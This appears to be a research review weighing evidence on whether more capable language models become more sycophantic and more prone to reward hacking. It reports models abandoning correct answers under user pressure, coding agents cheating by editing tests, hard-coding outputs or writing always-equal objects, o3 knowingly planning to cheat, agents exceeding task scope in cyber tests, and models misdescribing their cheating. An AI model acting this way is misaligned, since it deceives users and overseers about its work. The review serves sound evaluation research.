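Larger models gave up right answers less often when the user suggested a wrong one. Most of the drop came between 1 billion and 10 billion parameters, and the rate was roughly flat above that. In most model families, larger models were also more willing to accept a correct suggestion when their own first answer was wrong. Larger models were no better at correcting their own errors while the user was suggesting a wrong answer.

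The comparison may understate the benefit of size. Models abandoned correct answers most often on the hardest questions, and a larger model answers more hard questions correctly to begin with. Its correct answers therefore include more that models tend to abandon, yet it abandoned a smaller share overall.

Differences in training could still explain some of the trend. All 14 models had gone through instruction tuning, so the study cannot show the effect of size without it. The Llama 3 models also came from three different releases, and the later ones may have had better post-training as well as more parameters. Ministral 3 offers a fairer comparison because its three sizes belong to one release, but they span only 3 to 14 billion parameters. The Qwen models were also more easily swayed than those from other families.

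All the models were affected, giving up about 20% of their right answers on average. When the user wrote "we think the answer is X" and asked "what do we think", average accuracy fell from 57% to 28%. Claiming to be an expert made almost no difference. Seo and colleagues note that "we" may change the task, since a model could read it as a cue to continue a scene in which it already holds the opinion.

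A user can also push back without suggesting an answer. Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, asked models whether the reasoning in each of 304 short scenarios was valid or flawed. A typical flaw was blaming a drug for deaths when doctors had given it only to the sickest patients. After each answer, right or wrong, the user replied that it might be inaccurate and asked the model to rethink.

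| Model | Right at first | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected | Right after the challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 61.8% | 20.7% | 100% | 87.2% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 98.0% | 37.9% | 33.3% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.8% | 12.7% | 64.9% | 84.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 81.6% | 75.8% | 5.4% | 20.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.7% | 75.2% | 100% | 27.3% |

OpenAI's models show no steady trend. GPT-4-Turbo gave up right answers more often than GPT-3.5, and GPT-5.2 gave them up less often than either. The two Claude models differ in capability but gave up nearly the same share of right answers. GPT-3.5 corrected all of its errors, which is surprising for the weakest model in the group. The challenge may have pushed it towards whichever of the two labels was usually correct. GPT-4-Turbo made only about six errors and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about ten, so their correction rates are based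 on very few cases.

### Comparing o3 with GPT-4.1

Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, reports that more capable models are sometimes more sycophantic. Six models judged whether 200 hotel reviews, half of them fabricated, were genuine. The user then contradicted each verdict and asked the model to reconsider. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 abandoned a correct answer on 18.0% of the reviews, compared with 13.0% for GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before answering.

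Jittham attributes the difference to a ceiling effect, since GPT-4.1 initially called 92.5% of the reviews genuine and had little room to increase that share. That doesn't explain the result, because the user contradicted every verdict, so GPT-4.1 could have switched from "genuine" to "fabricated" on 185 reviews. A more relevant limit is the number of correct verdicts each model could abandon, which was 147 for o3 and 112 for GPT-4.1. Dividing each model's count of abandoned correct verdicts by its total removes the difference.

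| Model | Right at first | Right answers given up, as a share of all reviews | As a share of the model's right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.5% | 18.0% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.0% | 13.0% | 23% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.5% | 14.5% | 24% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 59.0% | 24.0% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.0% | 19.5% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.5% | 27.5% | 53% |

Jittham tested a reasoning and a non-reasoning model from each company. In the last column, the reasoning model did clearly better at Anthropic and DeepSeek, while the two OpenAI models were level. With 200 reviews, even the original five-point difference between o3 and GPT-4.1 could be due to chance. Sycophancy is also harder to interpret on this task, because people do only slightly better than chance at it. DeepSeek-V3 was right 51.5% of the time, so many of its right answers were probably lucky guesses. Dropping a guess when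 somebody objects can be reasonable.

The published figures also contain an error. GPT-4.1 initially called only 15 reviews fabricated, then changed its verdict on 31. At most 15 of those changes could have been from "fabricated" to "genuine", so at least 16 went the other way, and the number of reviews it called genuine must have fallen. But Jittham reports that it rose from 185 to 193. The drops in accuracy don't match the reported changes of verdict either, so this study is weak evidence in any direction.

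### Wrong hints on hard mathematics

Chang (2026), in *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control*, makes the strongest recent case that sycophancy rises with capability. Chang took the 100 problems with the longest solutions from the test set of GSM8K, a collection of school-level math problems, and added a wrong hint to each. In the hint, a user claimed to have calculated the answer and to be "pretty sure" of it. Chang told the models to work step by step and to trust their own verified result if it conflicted with the hint.

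GPT-3.5 solved 43 problems and never gave the hinted number. GPT-5.1 solved 76 and gave the hinted number on 8. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.01). A user who believed the hint would have accepted 8 of GPT-5.1's 24 wrong answers and none of GPT-3.5's 57.

An appendix to Chang's paper on causal judgment presents the same result as a replication of earlier work on larger models doing worse. The models, problem sets and figures are identical, down to the decimal places in the longer tables, so the two reports describe one experiment and should count once.

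GPT-3.5 did often follow hints in another of Chang's tests, which used a broader sample of 500 GSM8K problems with shorter solutions. When asked for an immediate answer, GPT-3.5 gave the hinted number on 68% of these problems and GPT-4o on 44%. When asked to think step by step, GPT-3.5 gave it on 87% and GPT-4o on 54.5%. The more capable model was less sycophantic both times, but Chang did not give GPT-5.1 these prompts.

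Only one setup covers all three models on both sets of problems. In that setup, a judge model reviewed each answer and sent rejected ones back for another attempt. Chang tried each of the three models as the judge and got a range of results.

| Model answering | Hinted answer given, 100 hard problems | Hinted answer given, 500 easier problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 24.4% to 32.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% to 1% | 0.2% to 1.2% |
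| GPT-5.1 | 3% to 4% | 0.2% to 0.4% |

On the easier problems, the weakest model was by far the most sycophantic, so its zero sycophancy on the hard ones doesn't show that it resists pressure. Chang argues that a model must be able to build a plausible argument for a wrong hint before it can adopt it, and that GPT-3.5 could not do this on hard problems. If so, sycophancy could appear on harder problems as models improve.

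The evidence for that mechanism is thin. Copying a number from a prompt takes no mathematical ability, and GPT-3.5 did it readily when asked for an immediate answer. GPT-5.1's behaviour doesn't support the mechanism either. According to Chang, in its 8 failures it worked out the correct answer, noted that the hint was wrong and then gave the hinted number anyway. That involves no argument for the hint and looks more like a slip at the last step, or possibly an error by the software that extracted the final number, since the model had just mentioned the hint.

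Another figure weakens the comparison between easy and hard problems. Chang's full results for the easier set also include a 0% sycophancy rate for GPT-3.5 with the judge-and-retry method, alongside the runs at 24% to 32%, with no explanation for the difference. The paper says the judge never sees the correct answer, but the judge's instructions in the appendix include it. Running GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.1 with the same prompts on both sets, without a judge, would help settle whether difficulty or prompting produced the 0% result.

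### Flattery and one-sided advice

An assistant can also be sycophantic when users ask for advice on decisions that have no single right answer, by praising the user or by mentioning only the arguments on the user's side. Conlon and Schwardmann measured this in 30 tasks, such as choosing investments and sharing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and most then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the participant's leaning than one that opposed it.

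To see how typical the chatbot in their experiment was, Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. The chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model, and newer models were not clearly more sycophantic than older ones. AI judges scored most of the conversations, and their scores correlated strongly with those of human research assistants.

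This is the most direct evidence about what users have received over time, but a trend across release dates can't isolate the effect of capability. Developers may have trained newer models against sycophancy, especially after OpenAI withdrew an overly agreeable version of GPT-4o in April 2025. A flat trend could mean that models tend to become more sycophantic with size but better training has cancelled this out. It could equally mean that neither size nor training matters much for this kind of advice.

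Models can also be too generous as evaluators. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *SycoPhantasy*, asked six small vision models to score how well 173,810 computer-generated portraits matched written descriptions of fantasy characters. They called a score sycophantic if it was at least 70 out of 100 but the model's reasons mentioned few of the details in the description. The smallest model, with 450 million parameters, gave sycophantic scores 22.3% of the time, compared with 6% to 12% for the other five, which had 4 to 8 billion.

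Shah and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between this rate and the logarithm of model size. The smallest model accounts for much of this correlation, which is about −0.71 among the other five. That is too uncertain, with so few models, to establish a trend. The models also came from six different developers, so the effect of size can't be separated from that of training. No user expressed an opinion in these tests, so "sycophancy" here means careless generosity. The result is more relevant to how far small models can be trusted as AI judges than to whether they give in to people.

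An AI assistant could become more sycophantic even if its underlying model becomes less so. Many assistants now remember facts about their users, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how this affects 14 models. Placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average. Earlier conversation that revealed someone's personality also raised it, even when that person was not the user. A long stretch of neutral analytical text lowered it slightly. Comparisons of models without memory would miss the effect of memory on sycophancy.

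## Coding models that pass tests without solving the task

The gap between rated and actual helpfulness can be measured more cleanly in programming than in conversation. Developers usually judge a program by a test suite, and researchers can check the same program with hidden tests or ask an experienced programmer to review it.

Hidden tests, the stricter check, are sometimes wrong too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, an audit of coding benchmarks, warns that tests taken from a project's own history can be too strict, because programmers wrote them to check one particular change. Such tests reject good programs and make the gap look too large. Hidden tests can also be too lenient. Gabor and colleagues found three programs written by Anthropic's Claude Code that passed both the visible and the hidden tests without solving the problem in general.

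Whether cheating appears to rise or fall as models improve can also depend on the denominator. Suppose a weak model passes the visible tests on 20 of 100 problems, 4 of them by cheating, and a strong model passes on 80, 8 of them by cheating. Cheating doubles from 4% to 8% of all problems, but halves from 20% to 10% of passing programs. *Countdown-Code* uses the share of passing programs, because a model that failed every visible test would otherwise have a cheating rate of zero. Gabor and colleagues warn that this misses some cheating, since agents sometimes hard-code a few answers and still fail the visible tests.

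### Tasks that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered coding tests to contradict the task description, so any program that passes must violate the specification. It used 103 contest problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems reported in open-source Python projects. In the "one-off" version, one test requires a wrong value, such as 3 where the right answer is 2. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both values. The instructions told the models not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test looked flawed.

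More capable models generally cheated more. GPT-5, which performed best of the eight models on the original tasks, cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. Anthropic's models were an exception to the trend, as Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI's newer models showed less improvement.

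Cheating is less closely tied to capability than it first appears. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the strongest models cheated at similar rates, with GPT-5 at 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 at 50% and OpenAI's o3 at 49%. Only successful cheats count, and some take skill. GPT-5, for example, satisfied two contradictory tests by writing an object that compares as equal to any piece of text. A weaker model that tried this and failed would count as honest. But skill can't be the whole explanation, since the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing the tests, which is easy.

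The prompt affected cheating rates at least as much as the choice of model. On the conflicting contest problems, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time when told only to implement the specification and leave the tests alone. Under the strictest prompt, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. A comparison using only the loose prompt would therefore have missed GPT-5's large improvement over o3 under the strict one. Prompts had less effect on the SWE-bench tasks, where a looser version raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66%. Letting GPT-5 stop and ask for human help lowered its rate from 54% to 9%.

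The cheating rate on *ImpossibleBench* also differs from the gap between rated and actual helpfulness, because correct programs fail the altered tests and are underrated. If a model cheats on 54 of 100 impossible tasks and writes correct programs for 30 of the others, 54% of its programs pass the tests and 30% meet the specification, a gap of 24 points. *ImpossibleBench* therefore measures how readily a model will break a specification to pass tests, not how much an ordinary test suite overrates its work.

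Results for models released since then suggest that capability is an even poorer guide. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small Python tasks, such as recognising palindromes, each with four sound tests and one that contradicted the description. They told the agents to follow the specification, not to modify the test file, and that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Each model made 120 attempts, some under pressure such as a threat of shutdown.

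| Model | Attempts with cheating | Cheating attempts whose report clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 120 | none to report |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 120 | none to report |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 (65%) | 23 of 78 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 (69%) | 30 of 83 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 (69%) | 70 of 83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 (86%) | 19 of 103 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 (100%) | 0 of 120 |

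All of these models can presumably write a palindrome checker, so differences in capability probably don't explain why their cheating rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Two AI judges agreed that in 97% of the cheating attempts, the agent's reasoning had recognised the conflict between the specification and the test. When Ozer and Nti added guidance that the specification takes priority over a contradictory test and that the agent should report the conflict, none of the seven models cheated in any of the 280 attempts. Much of the original cheating may therefore reflect how models resolve ambiguous instructions, and developers can change that through training or better prompts.

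The last column matters because a developer may read the agent's report as well as the test results. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.7-Plus cheated equally often, but Kimi usually disclosed it in its report. A user who reads that report has little reason to overrate the program, even though the test score is just as misleading as Qwen's.

### Contest problems with honest solutions

Tasks that can be solved honestly are closer to ordinary work. EvilGenie, a benchmark by Gabor and colleagues, uses 154 hard contest problems from LiveCodeBench. The agent has ten minutes to work in a folder that contains the problem, a testing script and most of the test cases, all of which it can read and edit. The researchers hold back 30% of the cases, up to ten per problem, without telling the agent.

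Nine of the problems are ambiguous, either because the tests accept only one of several valid answers or because a test is wrong. The results below are for the companies' own coding agents on the other 145 problems, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Agent and model | Passed the visible tests | Also passed the hidden tests | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5 | 114 | 112 | 2 |
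| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92 | 91 | 1 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 | 70 | 64 | 6 |

The gap was at most about 4 percentage points and did not rise or fall consistently with the agents' success rates. Claude Code's true gap is somewhat larger, because counting its three faulty programs that passed every test would raise the difference from 6 programs to 9. Two of the original six were honest attempts that ran too slowly on the hidden cases. Claude Code more often wrote "heuristic" programs, which might solve small inputs properly and return a fixed guess for large ones. These made up 21% of its answers, but most failed the visible tests, so they were not mistaken for solutions.

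Codex hard-coded test answers on four of the nine ambiguous problems, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. Some of these problems are almost impossible to pass honestly, like those in *ImpossibleBench*. But Zhong and colleagues measured cheating rates of only about 0% for GPT-5 and 5% for Claude Sonnet 4 on impossible contest problems when the models had a full set of tools. Gabor and colleagues suggest that a model is more likely to hard-code an answer that is valid but arbitrary than one that is wrong. With only nine problems, though, a single case changes the rate by 11 percentage points.

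Gabor and colleagues tested ten models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024 to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with the same set of tools and found no significant change in reward hacking over time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stood out for hacking on the unambiguous problems, but on the ambiguous ones, o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked more than it did. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, newer models solved more problems and had lower hacking rates.

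The fall at Anthropic is consistent with *ImpossibleBench* and with the zero rates that Ozer and Nti measured for the Claude 5.5 models, so results from three sets of tasks agree for this one developer. None of them can separate the effect of greater capability from that of changes in Anthropic's training. Hacking may also have moved to harder tasks, as Gabor and colleagues caution. The comparison has other limitations. For example, GPT-5.5 ran at medium reasoning effort while most of OpenAI's reasoning models ran at high, and one AI judge did the initial screening for all ten models.

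### Repairs that maintainers would reject

Tests check behaviour, but a programmer who has to maintain the code also cares about clarity, style and side effects. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, therefore used human review as a stricter check in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written repairs for SWE-bench Verified issues, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The repairs came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

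Maintainers are inconsistent judges. They accepted only 68% of the original human repairs, although the projects had once adopted all of them. After METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68 to adjust for this, the automatic grader's pass rate was on average 24 percentage points above the maintainers' acceptance rate. Agents don't see the grader's tests in the standard version of SWE-bench, so writing code to fit those tests did not cause this gap.

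The gap widened by 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. METR treats this as weak evidence. When METR left out GPT-5, which was not the leading model on this benchmark at its release, the trend fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap widened on repairs to the Sphinx project but appeared to narrow on repairs to scikit-learn.

Without the adjustment for inconsistent reviewers, the gap widened by 15.5 points a year. Part of that increase comes from rising pass rates alone, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. If every repair that passed the tests were as good as the human ones, maintainers would still reject 32% of them. The unadjusted gap would then be 13 points for a model that passed the tests on 40% of issues and 26 points for one that passed on 80%.

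The reasons for rejection changed as the models improved. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, test scores rose sharply, but maintainers also found more repairs that passed the tests without fixing the problem. The step from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality, so fewer passing repairs were rejected as untidy. Five models are too few to establish a pattern, and the newest dates from 2025. METR also notes that the agents had one attempt each and no feedback, so better prompting might close much of the gap.

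### Programs of thousands of lines

SWE-bench repairs usually change a few lines, whereas each of the 30 tasks in SpecBench, the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, requires an agent to build a whole system. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines for a parser to 110,000 for an operating-system kernel. Tasks average 59 visible and 93 hidden tests. The gap is the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate.

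The gap was smaller for more capable models, as measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, but it didn't reach zero for any model. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, still had gaps of about 43 to 48 points.

Every model passes almost all the visible tests, so the gap is roughly 100% minus the hidden pass rate, and it narrows because stronger models' programs fail fewer hidden tests. The narrowing still matters to a developer who sees only the visible score, because that score overstates a stronger model's work by less. But it doesn't show that stronger models are less inclined to exploit tests.

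MMLU is also a rough guide to programming ability, and the models ran in different agent programs. GPT-5.2-Codex ran in Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, and the open models in OpenCode. The choice of agent program mattered less than the model in another benchmark, *BAITBENCH* (2026), which placed optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Moving GPT-5.4 from its own agent program to OpenCode raised its judged hacking rate from 51% to 58%, and the same change lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate from 71% to 67%. The gap between the two models shrank from 20 percentage points to 9.

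Longer tasks had larger gaps. At the 90th percentile, meaning among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The worst gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000. However, length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the gap (R² = 0.21). Some short programs have parts that interact in difficult ways, and some long ones divide neatly into separate pieces.

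Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference between visible and hidden test results a "reward hacking gap", but deliberate cheating was rare in the programs they inspected. More often, an agent built each feature separately and the features did not work together. One SQL database passed all its visible tests, which tried each kind of query alone, but only 35% of the hidden tests, which combined them. *BAITBENCH* supports this distinction between cheating and other failures. Most of its runs did at least slightly worse on hidden data whether or not they had cheated, but the loss was much larger in runs that a judge labelled as hacking. The judge had seen the hidden scores, so this comparison is not an independent check on the labels.

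Claude's C Compiler shows how a gap can arise without cheating. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote this 186,000-line program under human supervision, and it passes a standard suite of more than 900 C programs. On SpecBench it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. It usually compiled valid programs correctly but accepted many invalid ones it should have rejected. The suite used in its development contained only valid programs, so it gave the model no feedback on whether the compiler rejected invalid ones.

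Extra search did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden test scores. Zhao and colleagues let each agent revise its work over many steps, using three different strategies for choosing which version to develop further. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and in several settings it grew late in the run. On the C compiler task, the agent wrote a 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later produced a 2,900-line table that stored the expected output of each visible test program, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure chose versions by visible score, so it kept the table.

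An earlier experiment by the same team shows the effect of search more clearly. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 tried to speed up 43 routines that run on graphics processors. The agents saw how fast each routine ran alone, while the researchers also measured whether it sped up the training of a complete model. The share of tasks with an apparent speed-up exceeded the share with a real one by 26 percentage points after 10 steps and by 58 after 100. The models did not change during a run, so the gap widened because of optimization pressure. The models did not rank consistently across tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate of gains that were not real on these routines, at 84%, but the lowest rate on a set of algorithm-design problems, at 33%.

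Adding visible tests narrowed the gap on some tasks and widened it on others. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database but rose by 25 points on the C compiler. They suggest that better tests help when an agent can build the right program but has no incentive to, and can widen the gap when the program is too hard for it.

### How task difficulty reconciles the results

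Cheating rose with capability in ImpossibleBench and showed no overall trend in EvilGenie, while in SpecBench the gap fell as capability rose. Much of this disagreement is explained by whether the model could have passed the tests honestly. If a model tends to choose whichever is easier, exploiting the tests or doing the work honestly, as in the account given earlier, then the effect of capability depends on the task.

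No honest solution can pass the tests in *ImpossibleBench*, so extra capability can make a cheat easier to write, but a model still has to cheat to pass. EvilGenie uses a fixed set of solvable problems, so a more capable model has less need to cheat. That need can return on longer tasks, such as the largest in SpecBench, where ordinary failures also become more common.

Models cheat more when researchers make the honest work harder and keep the shortcut equally easy. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) did this in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* with puzzles such as Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi, leaving a file with the solution and a bug in the game's code for the model to find. Most of the five models cheated more often at each higher level of difficulty. In Thaman's benchmark, too, every model's exploit rate rose on the harder variants. One result in *ImpossibleBench* seems to conflict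 with these findings, because models cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones. But no task in that benchmark could be solved honestly, so only the difficulty of cheating varied. Zhong and colleagues point out that a model working in a large body of code may need time to understand it even to take a shortcut.

The same explanation fits a benchmark of very long tasks. *ProgramBench* (2026) asks models to rebuild 200 existing programs from scratch. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but only 3.0% of its programs passed at least 95% of the tests. When the models had internet access, a panel of nine AI judges flagged the three stronger models for cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks. Most of the flags were for looking up the original source code, which the instructions had forbidden. The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of these models' tasks, so the true rate of cheating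 is uncertain.

Cheating depends on more than difficulty, because a model can cheat only if the task leaves an opening. In *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), where agents run their own training experiments, no agent hacked on one set of mathematics problems, while the detector flagged most runs on another benchmark. Models also differ in what they do when an opening exists. GLM-5.2 averaged 1.6 hacks per run, usually by writing training data from the test questions it had failed. The two GPT models averaged 0.3 and 0.1, mostly by rerunning an experiment until chance gave a better score. No model could pass Ozer and Nti's tasks honestly, yet the Claude models refused to cheat and Gemini 3.6 Flash always cheated.

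A model's skill is also a poor predictor of its willingness to hack. Across the 12 models that Roth and colleagues ranked, the correlation between a model's hack rate and its success rate in games without hacking is about 0.3, or about 0.1 without the weakest model.

The explanation based on difficulty remains a hypothesis, because no study has tested the same models, under the same instructions, on impossible, solvable and very long tasks. It also doesn't settle whether the gap narrows or widens in ordinary use. In SpecBench, the gap narrows as models' MMLU scores rise and widens as programs grow in lines of code. To combine these trends, researchers would need to know how much longer the programs people request become with each new generation of models.

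## Cheating found when outside bodies test frontier models

METR measures how capable new models are by the length of task they can complete, and cheating can distort this measure badly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% *time horizon* as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR estimates it by giving the model six attempts at each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fitting a curve to its success rate against task length.

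Software scores the tasks, so a run that exploits a flaw in the scoring counts as a success until somebody notices. METR looks for such runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several reviewers then decide whether to change the score. The same runs can therefore give one time horizon that counts cheating as success, which reflects rated helpfulness, and another that counts it as failure, which is closer to actual helpfulness. The difference between the two measures the gap in hours of human work instead of percentage points.

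### Three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

The gap was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR (2026) evaluated before its release and reported on in June. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model tested on its ReAct harness, the program that gives a model tools and passes the results back to it. The post does not include the rate.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
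|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 23 times the lowest, and METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Other benchmark results that OpenAI shared, together with the long-term trend, suggested that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, so the 270-hour figure is almost certainly too high. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* compares the result with the 16 hours of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Sol ranks behind that model if its cheating counts as failure and far ahead of it if the cheating counts as success.

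A modest amount of cheating can produce a ratio this large. Suppose a model honestly completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 50% of eight-hour tasks, which gives it a time horizon of eight hours. If it also passes another 20% of the eight-hour runs by cheating, and those runs count as successes, its success rate at eight hours is 70%. A logistic curve through 80% and 70%, drawn against the logarithm of task length, doesn't fall to 50% until about 210 hours. Cheating has raised the eight-hour success rate by 20 percentage points but made the horizon 26 times as long, so a ratio between horizons is a poor guide to how many runs were overrated.

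If models cheat mostly on tasks they would otherwise fail, leaving out the cheating runs removes mainly failures and inflates the estimate. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting every cheating run as a failure gives 11.3 hours, a cautious estimate of what Sol can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. But the gap depends on what Sol did, and 11.3 hours is a better estimate of that.

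Uncertainty about the human completion times has a much smaller effect. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in those times, as large as the usual spread between people, would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error in human times affects every model's horizon, so it can leave the trend intact, whereas cheating can change the trend because some models cheat much more than others.

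METR's evaluation of Sol was not fully independent. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that the public shouldn't rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

### From o3 to GPT-5.6 Sol

A year earlier, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described cheating by OpenAI's o3. An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks. It cheated more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, so the rate there was roughly 30%. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually cheated in every run.

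In METR's evaluations, o3 thus had a cheating rate of under 1% on HCAST and about 30% on RE-Bench. METR notes that o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made it easier to exploit and may have drawn the model's attention to that option. It also suggests that the RE-Bench tasks may have been harder, or that the program that ran the model may have caused the difference. A new model tested mainly on tasks like RE-Bench would look much less honest than one tested mainly on HCAST, even if the two behaved identically on the same tasks.

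Misunderstanding the task doesn't explain all of o3's cheating. After o3 had produced one plan to cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On some other tasks it reliably answered yes. On the task where METR tried telling o3 not to cheat, the instruction made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most of the 20 runs for each wording. GPT-5 complied almost completely under the strictest *ImpossibleBench* prompt, so the effect of a warning seems to depend on the model and the task. METR's human contractors had a financial incentive to score well on the same tasks, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way.

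METR had the impression that o3 cheated substantially more often than earlier models, but had not measured the overall rate across models. Two months later, METR's *Progress Report* (2025) reported that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases of cheating, but it gave no rate that could be compared with o3's.

METR added GPT-5.4 to its tracker in April 2026. According to Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news article, METR's preliminary results give the model a time horizon of 5.7 hours under standard scoring and 13 hours if cheating counts. If those figures are right, counting cheating makes the horizon 2.3 times as long.

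Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the horizon under standard scoring roughly doubled, from 5.7 to 11.3 hours, while the ratio between the two ways of scoring rose from 2.3 to at least 23. The gap appears to widen with capability, but this comparison covers only two models from one developer, which probably trained them differently, and the task suite exaggerates the increase. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. GPT-5.4 stayed below that limit under both kinds of scoring, but Sol's higher figure depends on extending the curve far past it. This would have raised the ratio even if both models had cheated equally often.

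The published horizons can't show whether the ratio also rises for other developers. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, but its tracker gives each model's horizon only after reviewers have rescored the cheating. Publishing a second horizon for every model, with the cheating counted, would make the comparison possible. Developers seem to differ in how often their models cheat. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports rates from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok on CheatBench, a benchmark by the Center for AI Safety.

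METR found the same kind of behaviour when it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. When these companies' agents faced hard tasks, they routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to (*Progress Report*, 2026). Some of the apparently successful runs on METR's longest tasks turned out to involve cheating. This fits the account in which cheating becomes more attractive as honest work gets harder. It also means that cheating distorts scores most on the tasks that separate the strongest models.

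### The UK government's cybersecurity tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used its own tasks to look for a trend in cheating across developers. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), models had to find a hidden sequence of characters in a simulated computer system. The tasks required hacking, but only within a defined scope. AISI did not prompt any model to cheat, and it counted a run as cheating if the model went outside that scope or did something the rules prohibited.

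A language model reviewed the full record of each run. Every model AISI tested tried to cheat in some runs, and the rate did not clearly rise or fall with capability. AISI concludes that the details of training, including training intended to make models follow instructions, strongly influence cheating. This agrees with the comparisons by Thaman and by Gabor and colleagues, but AISI inferred it from the lack of a trend with capability and did not vary training itself. AISI's results are the best outside evidence on the question because it applied the same monitor and definition of cheating to models from several developers.

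The rate of cheating attempts can overstate the gap between rated and actual helpfulness, because an attempt may fail or reviewers may catch it. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for the capability results it publishes, and to the best of its knowledge no cheating has inflated them. The gap in those final scores may therefore be close to zero even though the attempt rate is well above zero. A company that relied only on the automatic score would not get this correction.

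Asking the models was not a reliable way to find the cheating because they did not consistently acknowledge it. They said it was wrong less than half the time. Even when a model acknowledged what it had done, it often described the action as allowed. AISI thinks this may sometimes reflect a real misunderstanding of the rules, so these answers can't simply be counted as lies.

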